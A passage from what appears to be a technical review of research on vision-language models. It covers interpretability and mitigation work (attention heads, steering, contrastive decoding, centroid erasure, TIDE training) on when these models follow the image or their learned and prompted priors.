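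| Qwen2-VL 7B | 87.13 | 47.48 | 83.65 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 84.52 | 43.30 | 82.61 |

When the question was about "most" strawberries, the models often gave the color in the picture instead of the typical color of strawberries. This is the opposite of the usual language-prior error.

Early decoding on the "most" questions suggests that the usual color leads at first and the pictured color overtakes it in the middle to late layers. This pattern is common only in LLaVA-Next, where the leading color switched for 58% of the color pictures, compared with 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro.

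*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences to complete instead of questions. In one item, the picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the text is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gives "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, it gives "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%. Across about 430 such items, the common-sense word was more probable than the pictured one in only 27% of them for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma 3 12B.

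That count slightly favors the image because, for each item, Ortu and colleagues chose the common-sense word that was most likely without the picture and the pictured word that was most likely with it.

They then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small units in a transformer layer that copy information between positions. They selected the 20 heads that most favored the common-sense word and the 20 that most favored the pictured one, nearly all in late layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, heads favoring the pictured word gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for heads favoring the common-sense word.

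Making one group of heads attend more to the text and the other less to the image raised the share of common-sense answers from 27% to 74% in LLaVA-NeXT. The opposite change lowered it to 16%. In Gemma 3, the share rose to as much as 83%, from a baseline reported as 18% in this experiment. The same intervention on 100 random heads had little effect.

Weakening the image attention of the heads that favor the pictured word did not change accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present in an image. These heads seem to matter mainly when the picture and common sense disagree.

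### Heads that bring in the prior

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, make the strongest case that models follow the image by default. They tested five models from three families with the questions "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?" By swapping activations between the two runs, they found a small set of heads, 2.5% to 4.8% of the total, that strongly influence which color the model gives. Most of these heads are in the second half of the network.

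They then set the output of the main group of these heads to zero. The last two columns show how often this made the model switch its answer to the competing color.

| Model | Accuracy, altered picture, "usually" | Changed answers, "usually" (%) | Changed answers, "this" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
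| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Without these heads, the models usually answered with the color in the picture, whichever question they received. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that a model reports what the picture shows unless a few heads bring in stored knowledge.

The two runs use different questions, so a simpler possible explanation is that the heads carry the instruction "usually" to the place where the model forms its answer. Removing them would then make the model answer as if it had been asked about the strawberry in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts, and they propose an experiment that varies both the prompt and the picture.

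A check with the same prompt but a different picture supports this caution. Removing the heads selected in this check changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture, far more in some models than the 0.8% to 7.5% in the main experiment. Part of the original imbalance evidently comes from how the heads were chosen.

The same circuit also appears with other odd pictures, such as one of a snowplow clearing sand. On these pictures, removing the heads changed between 38% and 59% of the prior-based answers and between 4% and 14% of the picture-based ones. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

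### Why the accounts seem to disagree

The results conflict much less than the papers' titles, which suggest that one group of researchers found that vision dominates and another found that language does. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe a failure to act on visual evidence, but every model they tested answered with the pictured color on most of the color items. They set out to explain the remaining 4% to 43%.

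Lietzow and colleagues kept only examples for which the model gave the pictured color when asked about "this" object and the usual color when asked what color it "usually" is. This excludes cases where the model answers from its prior when asked about the picture, such as calling a blue strawberry red. The heads they identified explain how a model correctly recalls general knowledge despite a misleading picture. The mechanism may or may not be the same when the model wrongly recalls that knowledge instead of reporting what the picture shows.

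The prompt accounts for much of the remaining difference. In Golovanevsky and colleagues' experiment, changing "this" to "most" made the pictured color an error instead of the right answer, with the same picture and model. A model whose image input overrides its prior is therefore right on the first prompt and wrong on the second.

The effect of swapping activations also depends on the layer and the kind of swap. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues swapped activations between pictures, at layers tied to a crossover that occurs 36% to 71% of the way through the network. When they swapped only at the last position, where the model forms its answer, 0% to 1% of answers changed. Lietzow and colleagues made all their swaps at that position and found large effects, but they swapped between prompts, and the decisive layers began 52% to 76% of the way through. At the earlier layers, the last position had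 probably not yet gathered the color from the image positions.

Models of similar size also differ on the same task. The pictured color prevailed over the prior on 57% of the items in InternVL2 and 96% in LLaVA-OneVision.

The difference in task may matter most, because color is conspicuous and these internal studies barely cover counting, the main task in VLMBias. The closest evidence comes from the classifier that detected extra legs from the output of LLaVA-OneVision's vision encoder. This result shows that the encoder's output contains the information, but not how far the information gets through the rest of the model.

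Results for size are less reliable than those for color. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced "Which is bigger?" with "Which is smaller?", the models' answers agreed with their earlier ones only 48% to 54% of the time, so the models may have responded to a keyword instead of comparing the objects.

### Steering toward the picture

If the model represents the pictured color but still answers with the usual one, shifting its activations toward the pictured color should be enough to change the answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues took the average difference in activations between "this" and "most" questions and added it at the last position in several middle or late layers. Of the usual-color answers they tried to correct, 90% to 94% changed to the pictured color. The reverse shift worked only 46% to 57% of the time.

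Nooralahzadeh and colleagues got much smaller gains. They added the difference between altered and ordinary pictures at all positions. Accuracy on 293 held-out color questions rose by 1.4 to 3.4 points in three models. A second version used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and gained 2.0 to 3.8 points. In InternVL2, which made about 48 errors, this version corrected 14 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong.

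Much of the gap comes from how the two studies measured success. Golovanevsky and colleagues steered only on questions the model had answered wrongly, so they couldn't have detected any damage to correct answers. Their steering direction also represents a change in the question, which may simply strengthen the instruction to describe the picture, whereas Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' direction represents a change in what the picture shows. If the model lacked only visual evidence, adding more of it should have corrected more than a minority of the errors.

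### When the misleading text is in the prompt

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, studied a prior that the model has just read, rather than an expectation learned in training. They gave four VLMs a screenshot and asked which of four regions contained a target, such as a certain button. An added sentence named a region where the target had supposedly been earlier.

With the sentence added, the models got wrong 4.1% to 33.5% of the questions they had answered correctly without it, compared with 1.5% to 3.7% for an irrelevant sentence. In 69% to 99% of the new errors, the models answered with the region named in the text.

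Gong and colleagues compared the model's activations just before it answered when given the misleading sentence and when given the irrelevant one. Only 32 directions in the 4,096-dimensional activation space accounted for 50% to 64% of the squared size of the change on new examples. Removing a quarter of the change along 16 such directions restored the right answer in 60 of 66 cases. A change of equal size at right angles to these directions restored it in only 20 cases.

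This suggests that the correct location was still available to the model and that reading the sentence had shifted the decision away from it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the edit used activations from a run on the same screenshot in which the model was right, and those activations could have carried some information about the correct answer. The method also needs that second run, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a practical fix.

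They repeated the analysis after shuffling which activations belonged together when finding the directions. The resulting directions described the changes less well, but edits using them still restored 59 of the 66 answers. A direction can therefore change the model's behavior without being the best description of what the prior did to the model.

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point of failure by asking models follow-up questions instead of reading their activations. The models completed captions such as "Some women are playing ___ on the beach." In one picture, the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. If a model answered "volleyball," they asked it about the picture, with questions such as whether soccer is present, who is playing it, and whether the women are playing volleyball.

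The table compares cases where the model kept the wrong word it had chosen without the picture ("kept") with cases where it used the picture to correct that word ("corrected"). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Object present: kept / corrected | True relation: kept / corrected | False relation rejected: kept / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9 / 98.7 | 87.5 / 94.4 | 16.1 / 59.8 |
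| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1 / 78.2 | 74.4 / 89.4 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4 / 93.9 | 88.6 / 95.8 | 25.0 / 52.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8 / 95.4 | 83.8 / 97.5 | 29.7 / 61.1 |

Even when the models kept the wrong word, they could usually identify that soccer was present and that the women were playing it, but they often failed to reject the false statement about volleyball. Fang and colleagues therefore treat excluding misleading cues as the critical stage.

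However, the correct answer is "yes" for the first two kinds of question and "no" for the third, so a general tendency to answer "yes" would also produce high scores on the first two and low scores on the third. That tendency doesn't explain as easily why the gap between kept and corrected cases is widest on the third, though some gap is expected because the groups were defined by whether the model got the caption right. The results fit a model that detects the right object without firmly linking it to the right people, which is partly a failure of perception.

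### Invented images or guesses from text

A model that answers without an image might go straight from the words to a likely answer, or it might form something like an image internally and describe that. *Mirage Probes* tries to distinguish the two, mainly in Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 vision model.

The researchers labeled an answer given with the image as a likely mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as grounded if the model responded that it couldn't answer without the image. They also had a language model rephrase each question four times. If the five versions produced at least one likely mirage and one grounded answer, they took one of each as a matched pair. They then trained probes on the activations from the runs with the image.

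On the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, a linear probe on single answers was right 75.0% of the time for Ovis and 72.0% for Qwen. On MMMU-Pro, the figures were 65.0% and 57.8%. Probes based on the difference between two matched examples reached 97.4% and 96.0% on VQA-RAD, but comparing two examples is easier than classifying one.

The signal was strongest on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain little text to guess from. From this, the researchers hypothesize that mirages there involve invented visual content, while those on text-rich benchmarks are more often plain guesses. They leave the causal test to later work.

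The labels are a weak point because a model may give the same answer with and without the image when the image confirms its guess, and that answer would still count as a likely mirage. The probes also detected no signal in the vision encoder or the projector. The language model could still invent images later, so this result doesn't rule them out, but it doesn't directly support them. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to alter the supposed visual content and check whether the answer changes with it.

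### Contrastive decoding

If the visual evidence is present but too weak, a remedy could amplify it when the model chooses its answer. Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this without retraining. It runs the model once with the clear image $I$ and once with a noisy version $I'$, then subtracts the second set of scores from the first. If $s(a)$ is the score of answer $a$, the new score is

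$$s_{\text{new}}(a)=s(a\mid Q,I)+\alpha\,\big[s(a\mid Q,I)-s(a\mid Q,I')\big]$$

Take the blue banana, with made-up scores and $\alpha=1$:

| | Yellow | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Noisy image | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| New score | 3.2 | 4.2 |

"Yellow" scores about the same with and without a clear view of the image, so it gains little. The score for "blue" depends on the image and gains 1.6 points, so "blue" becomes the answer.

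This is often described as subtracting the prior, but the algebra gives a different picture. Scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. If the noisy image leaves the model with exactly the language prior, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(a)\;\propto\;\frac{p(a\mid Q,I)^{1+\alpha}}{P(a\mid Q)^{\alpha}}\;\propto\;P(I\mid a,Q)^{1+\alpha}\,P(a\mid Q)$$

With $\alpha=1$, contrastive decoding still counts the prior once but counts the image evidence twice. This helps a model that gives the image too little weight, but it makes a model that weighs the image correctly rely on it too much. In the earlier example with 80% "yes" answers and a 70% cue, contrastive decoding makes the model follow the cue, which lowers accuracy from 80% to 70%.

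A higher benchmark score after contrastive decoding may also have little to do with the image. *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yin and colleagues (2025) showed the method's gains on POPE come largely from a change in the distribution of answers. Some older debiasing methods raised their VQA-CP scores in the same way.

### Centroid erasure

Paruchuri and colleagues degrade the text instead of the image. They sorted activations from 2,000 photographs into 256 clusters, separately for text and image positions. Centroid erasure replaces each activation $x$ with the center $\mu$ of its cluster, or moves it part of the way there:

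$$x'=\mu+\beta\,(x-\mu)$$

With $\beta=0$, only the cluster's identity remains and all finer detail is gone.

This experiment covered seven models from four families on six tasks from BLINK, a multiple-choice test of visual perception. Erasing detail from the text lowered accuracy more than erasing it from the image positions in every model, by an average of 25.9 points compared with 6.5.

The comparison doesn't show that language is displacing vision. The erased text includes the question and the answer options, which any model needs, as Paruchuri and colleagues point out. They also erased the text at layer 12 and the image at layer 16. The text positions may have already absorbed information from the image when they were erased, so erasing them could have removed visual evidence too. In an exploratory test, erasing image detail lowered the score by 22 points at the output of the vision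 encoder but by only 2 at layer 16.

The proposed remedy is a form of contrastive decoding that uses the run with the erased text instead of the noisy image. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, in points. The first column uses one setting of $\beta$ for all tasks, and the second uses the best setting for each task, chosen after seeing the results.

| Task | One setting | Best setting per task |
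|---|---|---|
| Visual similarity | +8.9 | +10.4 |
| Detecting fake images | +7.6 | +11.4 |
| Art style | +6.8 | +6.8 |
| Counting | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| Spatial relations | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Relative depth | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| Average | +3.3 | +5.4 |

The largest gain for any model on one task was 16.9 points, again with the best setting. When the setting came from other tasks, five of the seven models still improved on BLINK. The method did not improve results on MMMU or MathVista, and it worsened free-form answers on OK-VQA. It also requires a second pass through the model. If too much influence from language were the general cause of visual errors, reducing it should help on more tasks.

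### Rewarding the use of the image

Training has a more lasting effect, but rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make a model use the image. Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a reward that was the same whether a correct answer was guessed from the text or based on the picture. The objective has to depend on what happens when the image changes. Preference training can do this by favoring an answer paired with the right image over the same answer paired with a wrong one.

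*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* gives a theoretical reason to want such a term. Under ordinary cross-entropy training, the best model that ignores the image has a loss only slightly higher than the best model that uses it. The difference is

$$H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,I)=I(A;I\mid Q)$$

where the right-hand side is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. In the example with 80% "yes" answers and a 70% cue, it is only 0.077 bits. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss says nothing about how a model should respond to them.

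The proposed method, TIDE, first trains the projector to match each question with its own image rather than with wrong ones. It then trains small additions to the language model on each question paired in turn with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind, and a wrong one of a different kind. The target is the normal answer for the right image and a refusal for the other three.

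With 3,000 training questions, the method reduced the rate of mirages on blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across all ten base models, which include versions of Qwen, Gemma, InternVL and Llama. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the rest involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. On MMStar, which was not used in training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while answer accuracy stayed within a point of the original.

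The examples with altered images accounted for most of the reduction in mirages. General training in refusal didn't have the same effect. The loss covered by the mathematical proof, which directly rewarded answers for depending on the right image, left mirages near their original level when used alone. Making a model's answers more sensitive to the image therefore doesn't teach it what to do when the image is missing or wrong.

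The method sometimes makes models decline to answer when the image is valid. One model, trained four times with different random seeds, declined on between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images. Declining also doesn't help with pictures like the blue banana, where the image is valid and the model should report what it shows.
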